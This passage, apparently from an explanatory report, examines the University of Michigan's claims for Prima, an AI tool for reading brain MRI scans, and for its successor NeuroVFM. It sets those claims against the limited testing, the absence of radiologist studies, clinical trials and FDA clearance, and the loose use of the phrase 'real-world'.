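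The University of Michigan makes stronger claims for Prima on its page for available inventions. *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence* describes Prima as software that can fit into existing hospital computer systems with little preparation of the data. The university also says that Prima will make accurate predictions across different hospitals and MRI machines. The tests on public datasets give only limited support for that claim, because they measured sensitivity for only a few conditions and did not measure the false alarm rate.

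Neither the announcement nor the invention page mentions a study with radiologists, a trial in patient care or clearance by a regulator. In the United States, a company would normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell Prima to hospitals as a diagnostic tool. Lyu and colleagues say they will release the trained model for "investigational use only". Other researchers could then study it, but the release would not make it an approved medical product.

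Prima's scores played no part in anyone's care during the test that Lyu and colleagues call "real-world". The phrase also appears in coverage of NeuroVFM, the laboratory's later model, and can give the impression that doctors already use these models. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) credits NeuroVFM with better triage than leading general models "in real-world testing". That comparison tested NeuroVFM on 300 selected studies, so its results can't stand in for a clinical trial of Prima.
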